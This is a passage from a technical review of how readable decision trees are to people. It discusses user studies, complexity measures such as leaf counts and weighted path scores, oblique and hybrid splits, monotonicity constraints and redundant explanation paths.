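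The most detailed study of how people read decision trees is the 2016 survey by Piltaver and colleagues. Its trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects, using facts like whether the animal lays eggs and how many legs it has. This required only elementary biology, so no respondent had a large advantage. The 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves, 2 to 4 answers per question and depths from 2 to 7, and were small enough to read on a screen.

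The survey had 98 questions. Its 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. All 69 classified animals, and 52 went on to the other tasks.

| Task | Questions | Respondents | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 30 | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain what would change its class | 18 | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
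| Validate a statement against the tree | 23 | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover an unusual property | 8 | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

In the other 19 questions, respondents rated the 11 trees one at a time and compared eight pairs of trees.

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. Someone who guesses whether a tree agrees with a statement will be right half the time, but guessing rarely helped in the discovery task, where respondents had to name both the unusual property and its value. Familiarity with animals may also have raised the scores, since anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can name its class without looking at the tree.

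Piltaver and colleagues also guarded against other distortions. Respondents had to answer a practice question correctly before each task. They saw the questions in different orders, so that practice and fatigue affected all questions equally. After each task, they could compare their performance with the best, average and worst results. In later interviews, respondents described this as a competition that motivated them to be quick and correct.

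Experience mattered most in the harder tasks. The data-mining experts were right 89% of the time in the discovery task, compared with 64% for the students. In the explanation task, the experts were right 96% of the time and the students 83%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements. A tree that experts can use to discover something new may therefore be much less useful to students, even if both groups can trace a case through it.

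### Whole trees and single questions

In the rating task, respondents rated each tree on a five-step scale from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues then calculated the correlation coefficient between the average ratings and several measures of the tree. The coefficient is 1 if two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

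| Measure of the tree | Correlation with average difficulty rating |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but it was calculated from ratings averaged over 52 people. Individual ratings mostly fell within one step of the average, which is a lot of variation on a five-step scale. The survey also used only 11 trees. If these are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.89 to 0.99 for leaves, 0.59 to 0.97 for nodes, and slightly below zero to 0.87 for depth. The survey is therefore good evidence that the number of leaves matters, but weaker evidence that it is a better measure than the number of nodes.

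For individual questions, the most important factor was instead question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must consult to find the answer. For the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which question depth increased by one step while the number of leaves and the branching factor stayed the same. Respondents took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. More leaves also made non-trivial questions slower and harder to answer, but the evidence for this was generally weaker.

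Both results can hold because respondents rated the whole tree, while a single question may concern only a small part of it. The survey's rating scale emphasized this difference by describing each level in terms of how quickly respondents could understand the tree, how easily they could remember it, and whether they could explain it to someone else. To remember a tree, they would have to remember all its rules, one for each leaf.

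In the small taxiing tree, for example, a plane that starts four metres from the centerline gets an alert after one question. If someone replaced the question about the time of day with a branch of 50 leaves, the whole tree would be much harder to check or remember, but following it for the plane at four metres would still take one question. At most, the reader might need a moment longer to find the right part of the page.

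Even for typical questions, the reading distance can grow much more slowly than the number of leaves. In a tree of yes/no questions, the average depth of a leaf is at least 2 with 4 leaves and at least 3.4 with 10. Going from 4 to 10 leaves multiplies the number of rules by 2.5 but can add as few as 1.4 questions to the average path, though it adds more if the tree is a long chain.

The task also matters. In the survey, the gap between the effects of question depth and leaf count was smaller for checking statements and discovering unusual properties than for classifying and explaining. Someone classifying an animal follows one path, but someone looking for an unusual property has to scan most of the tree, so the number of leaves roughly measures how much they have to read.

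The survey's response times for the explanation task need some caution, because each answer took as many mouse clicks as the question's depth. Deeper questions would have taken longer even if they had been no harder to understand. The classification task doesn't have this problem, because every answer took one click.

The survey can't show whether the same pattern holds for large trees. None of the 11 trees received an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to more complex trees. A tree with 200 leaves may not fit on a screen, so a reader could lose time scrolling or lose their place, even when following a short path.

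### Drawing, names and wording

In the comparison task, respondents saw two trees side by side and judged which was more comprehensible, and by how much. A score of 1 means slightly more comprehensible, 2 means more comprehensible, and 3 means much more comprehensible.

| Preferred tree | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram drawn by the program Orange | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
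| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Diagram drawn by Orange | Diagram drawn by the program Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallower branches on the left | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

The drawing style made a bigger difference than removing six leaves, and meaningful names made nearly as big a difference. A score based only on size measures neither, so it would give the same value to a tree about feathers and eggs and to the same tree with random labels in place of those words.

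The exact order of these effects is tentative because each line of the table comes from one pair of trees, and the effect of size depends on which sizes the researchers chose. A comparison between 4 and 40 leaves would probably have produced a higher score than 1.92. Respondents had also spent the whole survey reading Orange's diagrams, and Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased them towards that style. The scores record opinions, so they don't show that people make fewer mistakes with a diagram than with text.

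Two comparisons produced no clear winner. One compared a nine-leaf tree with three answers per question to a version with only yes/no questions. About 42% of respondents saw little or no difference. The rest had strong preferences but split evenly between the binary tree and the shallower three-answer tree. Averaging their responses hides this disagreement, and a score that rewards one style will suit only some readers.

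The other comparison was between two trees with the same branching factor and number of leaves, but depths of two and four. The average score was only 0.15, and the few people with more than a slight preference were again evenly divided. This fits the weak correlation between depth and ratings. Deeper trees in the survey seemed harder mainly because they tended to have more leaves. Limiting depth therefore seems useful mainly for limiting the number of leaves or keeping the longest path short.

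The survey's branching results also can't separate the effect of having more answers from the effect of combining two facts in one question. Most facts about the animals were yes/no, so Piltaver and colleagues combined them to create questions with three or four answers. One question asked whether an animal is aquatic and breathes, aquatic and doesn't breathe, or lives on land. A question like this is more complicated to read than one with three natural answers, such as a traffic light's color.

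The wording of a question can affect how well people follow a tree more than the tree's structure does. Respondents were slower and less often correct when checking a negated statement than a positive one, and they found the task harder. According to Piltaver and colleagues, this effect was greater than that of increasing the question depth, the number of leaves or the branching factor. For example, checking that "planes at three metres get an alert" is easier than checking that "planes at three metres do not get the all-clear", although the answer is at the same leaf.

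### Measures that count what lies on each path

On the basis of the survey, Piltaver and colleagues proposed two new measures. Both look at the path to each leaf, and both let the user give each leaf l a weight w_l:

- c₁ = the sum of w_l × d_l over all leaves, where d_l is the depth of the leaf
- c₂ = the sum of w_l × (the sum of the branching factors on the path to the leaf) over all leaves

If every weight is 1, c₁ adds up all the conditions in the tree's rules, and c₂ adds up all the answers a reader sees on the way to each leaf. In a binary tree every question has two answers, so c₂ is twice c₁ and ranks such trees in the same order. The two measures can rank trees differently only when the number of answers varies between questions.

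The versions of the taxiing rule from earlier sections show how this works:

| Version of the rule | Leaves | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position first | 6 | 9 | 33 |
| Yes/no questions only | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| Time first | 12 | 24 | 84 |

The original tree and the binary version are equally complex by c₁, but the binary version is much simpler by c₂ because its questions offer fewer answers. Both measures give a high complexity score to the version that starts with the time of day and repeats the question about position.

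With equal weights, c₁ had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey's ratings and c₂ had 0.90. Weighting each leaf in c₂ by its share of the cases raised its correlation to 0.94. (The same weighting turns c₁ into the average path length.) A simple count of the leaves had a higher correlation than any of these, at 0.97. Piltaver and colleagues developed and tested the measures on the same 11 trees, so a test with new trees and new readers would be more reliable.

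The argument for the new measures is that they can reflect what a particular user needs. For instance, a hospital could give high weights to leaves that predict a serious illness, so that a tree scores well only if doctors can reach those diagnoses quickly. A leaf count can't reflect such priorities. But the ratings don't show that readers would do better with such a tree, because the survey didn't cover trees whose classes differed in importance.

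### Trees against tables and rules

A size count is harder to interpret when the models take different forms. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning programs and three rule-learning programs. The students found the trees more understandable than the rules. Larger models seemed less understandable on at least one of the two data sets. Piltaver and colleagues point out that the trees in this study were simple and were probably rated lower because they contradicted what the students knew about the subject. If so, the ratings reflected both how easy a tree was to read and how plausible it seemed.

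Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, measured performance instead. Business students who had never used any of the formats worked with decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, faster and with more confidence when using tables, and most preferred tables in a vote afterwards.

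A decision table sets out combinations of conditions and gives the result for each. The taxiing rule can be written like this:

| Starting position | 8 a.m. to noon | Noon to 6 p.m. | Any other time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 m | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| 0.5 to 2.5 m | no alert | alert | alert |
| 2.5 to 3.5 m | alert | alert | alert |
| 3.5 m or more | alert | alert | alert |

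This table has 12 entries, twice as many as the small tree has leaves. Yet a reader can find any entry by going along one row and down one column, and can quickly see that no plane beyond 2.5 metres gets the all-clear. The table's layout gives readers some of the same help as a small size does in a tree. It stops helping once there are many conditions, because ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations.

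According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary of this experiment, larger models still led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. The students also found logical questions, such as checking a statement, considerably harder than classifying a case. Together with the animal survey, these results suggest that size affects people's performance as well as their opinions, at least for beginners.

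A larger tree can still be easier to use than a shorter list of rules. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about each of two surrogates for a model that predicts diabetes risk. One surrogate was a tree with 31 nodes (15 decision nodes and 16 leaves), and the other was a much shorter ordered list of rules. The students answered correctly more often with the tree, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

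The difference was especially clear in a question about patients taking arthritis medication. To answer it from the rule list, students had to realize that only the first three lines were relevant to these patients, and 65% did. 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. Everything in a tree that applies to such a patient is on or below one branch, while the reader of a list has to work out where the relevant part ends.

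The two versions differed in more than structure. The students saw the tree as a diagram but the rule list as program code, and the animal survey found a strong preference for diagrams over text. All the students could program, which should have reduced the rule list's disadvantage. The researchers also had to change some questions and answers to fit each model, so one version may have been easier for reasons unrelated to its format.

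The same students answered three questions about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They used a 15-node tree and a decision set, which is an unordered collection of rules. Although the tree was larger, they did at least as well with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. One question was whether the controller's action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it shouldn't. A reader can answer "yes" after finding one branch where it does, but must check the whole tree to answer "no". Tree size can therefore matter more for one answer to a question than for the other.

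### Counting the steps in a calculation

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the operations a computer performs to get the result for one case, a measure that can compare trees with quite different models. They tested it on 1,000 people recruited online, using decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability.

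Each participant worked out a model's output for one case and then for a slightly different one. For the tree they followed a diagram, and for the other models they filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. Friedler and colleagues used artificial data with two, four or eight features so that subject knowledge couldn't help. Most of the data sets had diagonal class boundaries, which require large trees, and the trees had no depth limit, so some paths were long.

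For one of their trees, an answer at depth five took 17 operations and an answer at depth ten took 32. At each question the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. That makes three operations per question, and the leaf itself adds two. For a case that ends at depth d, the total is therefore

operations = 3d + 2.

Within a tree, the operation count gives the same information as the depth of the leaf where the case ends. It does not depend on how many other leaves the tree has. Its advantage is that it also works for a neural network, which has no leaves.

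Friedler and colleagues found that participants took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations increased, and that the trees and logistic regression were easier to work with than the neural networks. They stress that these results apply to the models as presented. A different worksheet might have made the neural networks easier, and plain text might have made the trees harder.

In the animal survey, by contrast, greater question depth made classification slower but had no visible effect on correctness. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a reader takes the wrong branch at 1% of questions and never recovers. The chance of reaching the right leaf is then 0.99^d, or 98% at depth two and 97% at depth three. A difference of one percentage point is less than one person in a group of 69, so a survey of that size would easily miss it. At depths of five and ten, the figures are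 95% and 90%, a difference that would be much easier to detect with 1,000 participants. Long paths may therefore cause errors that don't show up in studies of small trees.

### Extra concepts and extra rules

Shortening a tree can make individual questions more complicated, which size counts don't measure. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem in decision sets. Their participants, recruited through the online job market Amazon Mechanical Turk, read rules about the preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

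The participants had three kinds of task. They worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, or decided whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different. Lage and colleagues measured accuracy and response time and asked how difficult each task was. They varied the rules in three separate experiments:

- **Size.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each result had 2 or 5 terms.
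- **Intermediate concepts.** The rules used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. Some versions gave each combination a name and defined it separately, and others wrote it out wherever it was needed.
- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

Intermediate concepts had the largest effect on performance, followed by size and then repetition. This order was the same for all the tasks and for both subjects, food and medicine.

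The result is relevant to trees because a cleverly defined predicate can make almost any tree small. Suppose an engineer defines a plane as "well placed" if it starts within half a metre of the centerline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. The taxiing rule then fits in a tree with one question and two leaves. This tree is simpler than the original by any count of nodes or leaves, but a reader who doesn't know the definition has to look it up and apply it, which means checking the same facts as before.

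Familiar concepts, such as a type of patient that a doctor already recognizes, may instead make a tree easier to read. The concepts in the alien experiments were new to everyone, so the experiments show only the difficulty of learning and applying unfamiliar ones.

The small effect of repetition suggests that asking the same question in several places may burden readers less than introducing a new idea. Joshi and colleagues' score counts both in full. However, repetition in a decision set differs somewhat from repetition in a tree, because a reader may have to scan every line of a decision set that mentions a fact, whereas someone tracing a case through a tree never sees the repetitions in other branches.

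The matching results for food and medicine are also less surprising than they seem, because Lage and colleagues used rules with an identical logical structure for both subjects and changed only the story and the words. An earlier experiment by Lage and others, which Friedler and colleagues describe, used people's responses to search for easily interpretable trees and neural networks. That search selected different size measures for different data sets. One measure may therefore work for rules of a similar form without being the best choice for every data set.

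Lage and colleagues note that earlier studies reached different conclusions about the effect of model size. In a study of models that predict house prices, people had more trouble simulating longer models. Other studies, including Allahyari and Lavesson's, found that larger models could sometimes be easier to interpret. One possible reason is that a short explanation can be easy to follow but leave out what a person needs to understand the system. In a study of a recommendation system, people formed a more accurate idea of how the system worked when its explanations were more complete.

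### Readers without training

Most people affected by an automated decision have never seen a decision tree. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw cards with 12 forms of explanation, including a decision tree, for tasks such as estimating a house price or identifying a bird. They chose and ranked the cards that would help them in various situations.

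The tree on the card had only two features and two levels of questions, but some participants found it confusing or too complicated, and one said it contained too much information. Others liked it. One called it the most logical form of explanation, and some used neighboring branches to see how a different house would get a different price.

This is evidence that even a very small tree can put off an untrained reader, but it doesn't show how often. Jin and colleagues collected comments and did not test whether participants could trace a case correctly. The complaints they quote came from people looking at a tree for identifying birds. In the image-based tasks, quite a few participants ignored the tree's structure and looked only at the highlighted parts of the picture. A tree about loan payments might get a different reaction.

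Many participants cared mainly about the branch that applied to them. One wanted their own house's position marked on the tree, and another suggested showing the first few branches and opening the rest on request. Both changes would reduce how much a person has to read without making the tree smaller. A score based on tree size would be the same whether or not the relevant path was highlighted.

The interviews also give some reason to doubt that the good results for decision tables apply to everyone. After the first five interviews, Jin and colleagues removed a card that presented rules as a table, because participants found it difficult to interpret. Five people are too few to contradict an experiment, and the card may have been badly designed. But results from business students who answer test questions with a table may not apply to members of the public who see one for the first time.

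In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a neural network to play Ms. Pac-Man and built a surrogate tree for it. They then asked 50 people to predict the tree's action in four situations, and recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. They report the results only as charts of individual responses, without an overall accuracy.

The tree's questions are about 16 numerical features that another neural network extracts from the screen. These features have no known meaning, so a typical question is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A participant can compare the numbers and reach the right leaf without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the animal survey's terms, their experiment tests classification with meaningless names, so success would not show that people understood the strategy.

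The printed tree also doesn't match the published test situations. It starts with a question about feature 13, but the four situations give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could answer it. The participants probably saw a different tree, or more information than the paper lists. Either way, everyone used the same tree, so the experiment couldn't have measured the effect of tree size.

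## What makes one question in a tree harder than another?

Every classifier is equivalent to a tree with a single question. For the 800-node taxiing monitor, we can define the predicate "Does the monitor give an alert?" and put it at the root, with one leaf for yes and one for no. This tree always agrees with the monitor, so it has perfect fidelity with only one internal node, but a reader learns nothing from it.

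The usual definitions allow a single predicate to be an entire classifier. Joshi and colleagues define a predicate as any function that assigns each case one of a finite number of answers, which includes classifiers. Torfah and colleagues define it as a function that computes a number from the inputs, together with a division of the possible numbers into answers. That function could be a neural network. A node count is therefore meaningful only if the list of allowed predicates is fixed first.

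Torfah and colleagues fix this list before the search starts. The list has to keep absurd questions out, because the weights only rank the questions on it. Suppose the monitor's own verdict were added to the list for the taxiing example with the lowest possible weight, 1. With Joshi and colleagues' formula and a budget of five nodes, the one-question tree would score 21 and have a fidelity of 100%. It would dominate every tree except those with at most one question about time and one about position, which score higher. In this formula, the least welcome question lowers the score by at most W points and the most welcome lowers it by 1, so no weight can make one opaque question lower the score by more than W easy ones do.

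The boundaries between a question's answers matter too. In Torfah and colleagues' artificial loan data, the pattern of refusals changed at ages 30 and 50, but the question about age had boundaries at 35 and 60. Suppose the network followed the pattern without exceptions and ages were evenly spread. Among applicants aged 18 to 34 with an income of at least $6,000, it would refuse those aged 18 to 29, a span of 12 years, and approve those aged 30 to 34, a span of 5. A tree with these predicates can't tell the two groups apart, so it would be wrong about at least 5 in 17 of these applicants, or 29%, however many nodes it had.

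### A weighted sum or a staircase

A milder version of the same problem arises when one question combines two features. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

monthly income in dollars + 200 × age in years ≥ 12,000.

Incomes range from $0 to $8,000 and ages from 20 to 60, both evenly spread. A tree that can test a weighted sum of features (an oblique split) needs one question. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the boundary with a staircase, as it did for the diagonal line x + y = 1. With four ten-year age bands, the best income thresholds are $7,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000. The tree uses three yes/no questions to separate the age bands and one income question within each band.

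| | Weighted sum | Staircase with 4 bands | Staircase with 25 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal nodes | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| Comparisons per case | 1 | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Multiplications and additions per case | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate results to keep in mind | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers to memorize to use the rule without the page | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| Cases that differ from the bank's rule | 0% | 6.25% | 1% |

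A 42-year-old who earns $3,500 has a total of 8,400 + 3,500 = 11,900 and just misses approval. Under the smaller staircase, this person falls in the band from 40 to 50, where $3,000 is enough, and gets the loan. Following the staircase takes no arithmetic, but it gives the false impression that the required income drops from $5,000 to $3,000 on an applicant's fortieth birthday. Under the real rule, each year of age counts as much as $200 of monthly income.

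The operation count that Friedler and colleagues tested also favors the sum. If we extend their count to include the extra lookup, the multiplication and the addition, the sum takes 8 operations and the smaller staircase takes 11. But this treats multiplying 200 by 42 as no harder than looking up an age. Although that is true for a computer, most people find the multiplication harder.

Long sums also make individual decisions harder to explain. *ConceptTree* (2026) compares a tree with a sparse weighted sum, built from the same concepts, for controlling a robot. It points out that the sum spreads the evidence over many concepts and gives no concise chain of reasoning for a single decision. A reader can still see how each feature contributed when a sum has two, but with ten has to weigh ten contributions against each other, even though the tree still has only one node.

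### Fewer nodes with larger questions

Several recent methods make trees smaller by allowing more complicated questions. In *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits*, Landi, Cascione and Guidotti (2026) let the program choose among several kinds of question at every node. Some are ordinary thresholds. Some use weighted sums of features, with a limit of two features meant to keep the questions interpretable. Others compare the case with examples from the training data, called pivots. For example, the question might be whether a loan applicant is within a certain distance of one earlier applicant, or closer to one earlier applicant than to another.

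On 25 data sets, these hybrid trees ranked above trees with only one kind of question, and their F1 scores were not significantly different from those of large collections of trees. The hybrid trees also tended to have fewer nodes. Landi and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of nodes. They did not test the trees on readers, but they are considering a study with human subjects.

Part of the advantage comes from having a longer list of questions. At any node, the best question on a longer list is at least as good, by the program's own measure, as the best on a shorter one. The one-node tree is an extreme case of this. The node count also leaves out the work needed to answer each question. Measuring the distance to a pivot across seven features takes seven subtractions, seven squarings, six additions and a square root, or 21 operations before the comparison. The hybrid trees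 took 0.32 seconds to make their predictions and ordinary trees took 0.0001 seconds, though some of that difference may come from how the researchers wrote the program. A doctor may recognize at a glance that two patients are similar, but that impression may not match the calculated distance.

In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) let each question test one feature against any number of ranges. A single node can send temperatures below 10 or between 20 and 25 degrees to the left and all others to the right. In a small artificial example, their tree needs two questions where an ordinary tree needs six.

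They also prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. If the class alternates across 20 intervals on a number line, an ordinary yes/no tree needs at least 20 leaves, and therefore at least 19 questions, while their tree needs one. But the chart that explains this one question still has 20 stripes. Their program, ShapeCART, finds the intervals by growing a separate decision tree inside each node, and the usual node count excludes those inner trees.

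On 26 data sets, ShapeCART's trees were on average 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than CART's at depth limits from two to six. Upadhya and Cohen call ShapeCART's trees "inherently interpretable" because a user can plot every question, but they concede that such a plot may take more effort to understand than a threshold. They leave tests with readers to future work. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, oblique splits can reduce the number of nodes but are harder to interpret if they involve many features.

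A fair comparison would give readers both versions of the same rule and measure how well they use each one. Until someone does that for these trees, their lower node counts show only that they are more compact.

### Thresholds, categories and the number of answers

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* argues that categories are easier to understand than numerical thresholds, because a category has a few fixed values while a threshold could lie anywhere. In one of its examples, from German credit data, the status of a checking account has four possible values: no account, a balance below 0, a balance from 0 to 200, and a balance of 200 or more. But one rule divides credit amounts at 10,841.5, and a reader can't tell why.

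The preprint supports this claim with examples, not with a test of readers, and the examples may show a problem with arbitrary cut points more than with numbers. Three of the four account categories are also numeric ranges, but they look natural because someone chose round boundaries in advance. Tree programs often place a threshold halfway between two neighboring values in the training data, which would explain the .5 in 10,841.5. Rounding that threshold to 11,000 would affect only amounts between the two figures, which anyone with the data can count. If there are few, rounding would barely affect accuracy. But 11,000 may still look arbitrary to a loan officer whose bank treats loans differently above 10,000.

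The evidence that questions with more answers are harder is weak. In the animal survey, the branching factor had little relation to the difficulty ratings. But extra answers do add rules to check. Upadhya and Cohen also tested a version of their trees with up to three branches per node. At a depth limit of six, its average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 86.2% for the binary version. They note that the explanation for a single case is no longer than in a binary tree of the same depth. However, a tree of depth six can have 729 leaves with three branches per node and only 64 with two, so the extra accuracy may mean much more work for someone who reviews the whole tree.

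### Features that hide a calculation

Some calculations make a question easier to understand. Torfah and colleagues' program computes the plane's starting position from its latitude and longitude. A question about the distance from the centerline is much easier than one about the raw coordinates, even though it involves more arithmetic.

A program can also discover such features. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026), which is about collections of rules, explains that weighted sums of logarithms can represent products and ratios. For example,

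log(debt) − log(income) ≤ log(0.4)

means the same as debt/income ≤ 0.4. A lender will recognize the second version at once. But if the program gives income a weight of 0.7 instead of 1, the feature becomes debt divided by income to the power of 0.7, which has no familiar meaning. The two questions use the same features and take one node each.

Experts may expect a weighted sum. Engineers who plan bridge maintenance use a bridge health index, which combines the condition of a bridge's parts into one number. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that an oblique split closely resembles such an index with a threshold that triggers repairs. Engineers may therefore find these splits easy, as long as the learned weights make sense to them. For readers without that background, the index is a new concept, and in Lage and colleagues'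 experiments new concepts affected performance more than size did.

### Predictions that move in the expected direction

A question can be easy to read and still puzzle an expert because the prediction changes in an unexpected direction. A monotonicity constraint prevents this. For loans, it might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. The following tree violates that constraint:

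- Is the monthly income below $4,000?
  - Yes: Is the applicant at least 40 years old?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**
  - No: Does the applicant have three or more dependents?
    - Yes: **refuse**
    - No: **approve**

A 45-year-old with three dependents gets the loan with an income of $3,000 but not with $5,000. None of the questions is difficult, and high earners may still do better on average. To find the violation, a reader has to compare leaves in different branches and notice that one person can meet all the conditions for both, apart from those on income. A score that adds up the weights of individual predicates can't reflect such a violation.

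Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, tested whether monotonicity constraints matter to the people who would use the rules. They ran a rule-learning program with and without them on two medical problems, one of them screening for dementia, and asked experts how willing they would be to use the resulting rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraints, which were also at least as accurate as the others.

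Two data sets can't show that monotonicity constraints never reduce accuracy, but there is a good reason why they often reduce it only slightly. If the expected direction is correct, the constraint removes only patterns that arose by chance in the training data, which can improve accuracy on new cases. If the expected direction is wrong, the constraint lowers accuracy. Suppose that 6% of patients are in danger because their temperature is too high and 4% because it is too low. A tree that uses only temperature and must treat higher values as more dangerous can be right about at most 96% of patients, while an unconstrained tree could be right about all of them. Using a derived feature, the distance from normal temperature, solves the problem here because danger rises steadily with that distance.

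In a position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), Freitas argues against using size as the only measure of comprehensibility and discusses monotonicity constraints as a way to make models more comprehensible and acceptable. The experiment by Pazzani and colleagues supports the claim about acceptability more directly than the claim about comprehensibility. An expert can refuse to use a rule precisely because they understand it. Constraints can also keep readers from learning something new, since they make the program suppress surprising patterns that might be real.

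### Setting weights from data

Joshi and colleagues give no method for deriving weights from readers' behavior, but an experiment could test their weights. Suppose two trees start with time and use the taxiing weights of 1 for time, 2 for position and 4 for clouds. One tree then tests clouds under one answer, and the other tests position under two answers. Both have a total weight of 5 and a score of 20, so readers should find them equally easy. If most readers find one easier, the weights are wrong for those readers.

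Choices between pairs of trees can also be used to estimate the costs. A common statistical model assumes that if a share p of readers prefers tree A to tree B, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = cost of B − cost of A.

Suppose that 60% of readers prefer a tree with one fewer question about time and 80% prefer a tree with one fewer question about clouds. The estimated weights are log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for time and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for clouds. The weight for clouds is then about 3.4 times the weight for time, compared with 4 times in the example above. Only the ratio matters, because the scale of the weights depends on how consistently people choose.

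Another option is to time readers as they answer each question. Suppose they take 2 seconds for a question about time, 3 for one about position and 8 for one about clouds. Joshi and colleagues' formula can't use these times directly as penalties, because it always gives the most welcome predicate a penalty of exactly 1 point. If the user sets the reward for an unused node separately, a reward of 9 with weights of 7, 6 and 1 gives penalties of 2, 3 and 8. However, times from a classification task suit a score that weights each node by the share of cases that reach it, because readers classifying a case skip the nodes it doesn't reach. A score for people who review whole trees needs times from a reviewing task.

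Weights based on people's preferences may differ from weights based on their response times, just as difficulty ratings and response times in the animal survey depended on different features of a tree. Preferences show what people like to read, while response times show what they can use quickly, as long as the researchers also count mistakes.

Lage and others used people's responses in their search to select among whole models, but did not estimate a weight for each question. Torfah and colleagues suggest an interactive search in which the user looks at one result and then asks for a more accurate or more explainable one. This helps the user find a good trade-off, but "more explainable" still means a higher score under the weights already entered. A program could collect more information by also having the user say which of two trees with equal scores they find easier.

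With hundreds of predicates, nobody could test every question separately. Researchers could instead run an experiment to estimate how much each property of a question, such as an extra answer, a multiplication or an unfamiliar term, adds to its difficulty. They could then use the estimates to set weights for untested questions. Unfamiliar terms would need separate estimates for each group of readers, since bridge engineers and people who live near a bridge don't find the same terms unfamiliar.

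## Is the path through the tree a good explanation of a decision?

Even when every question in a tree is easy, a path can contain conditions that the decision did not need. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has at least one of four problems:

- Has the applicant ever gone bankrupt?
  - Yes: **refuse**
  - No: Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?
    - Yes: **refuse**
    - No: Does the applicant owe taxes?
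      - Yes: **refuse**
      - No: Is the monthly income below $1,500?
        - Yes: **refuse**
        - No: **approve**

An applicant whose only problem is a low income goes through all four questions, so the path gives the explanation "no bankruptcy, no missed payments, no unpaid taxes, and an income below $1,500". Only the last condition matters, because the bank refuses everyone with an income that low. The low income is a sufficient reason for the refusal. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the tree's prediction whatever the other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if we removed any fact from the set.

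A smaller tree can't fix this, because no correct tree is smaller than the chain. An applicant with none of the four problems has to answer all four questions, since a "yes" to any skipped question would have meant a refusal. Every correct tree therefore has a path with all four questions, and the chain contains only those four. Whichever question comes last, a "yes" to it leads to a refusal after three irrelevant answers. Asking about the most common problem first shortens the average path, but some applicants still reach the last question.

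*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves the same for a rule of the form "yes if any of n facts holds". Every tree that computes this rule has a path with n conditions for which a single fact is a sufficient reason. Some long paths have no redundant conditions, though. The approved applicant's path also has four conditions, and all four are necessary.

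### How common are redundant paths?

The order of the questions sometimes determines whether a tree's paths contain unnecessary conditions. In the small taxiing tree that starts with the plane's position, every condition on every path is necessary. In the equivalent tree that starts with the time of day, nine of the twelve paths include the time unnecessarily, because it matters only for planes between 0.5 and 2.5 metres from the centerline.

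Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no redundant paths only if its paths amount to a set of rules that never overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. They argue that few functions allow this. Some of the simplest trees have redundant paths, such as a tree with two classes and two yes/no questions about different facts, one below the other. The lower question must separate the classes to be useful, so one of its leaves has the same class as the leaf directly below the root. The path to that leaf doesn't need the condition at the root.

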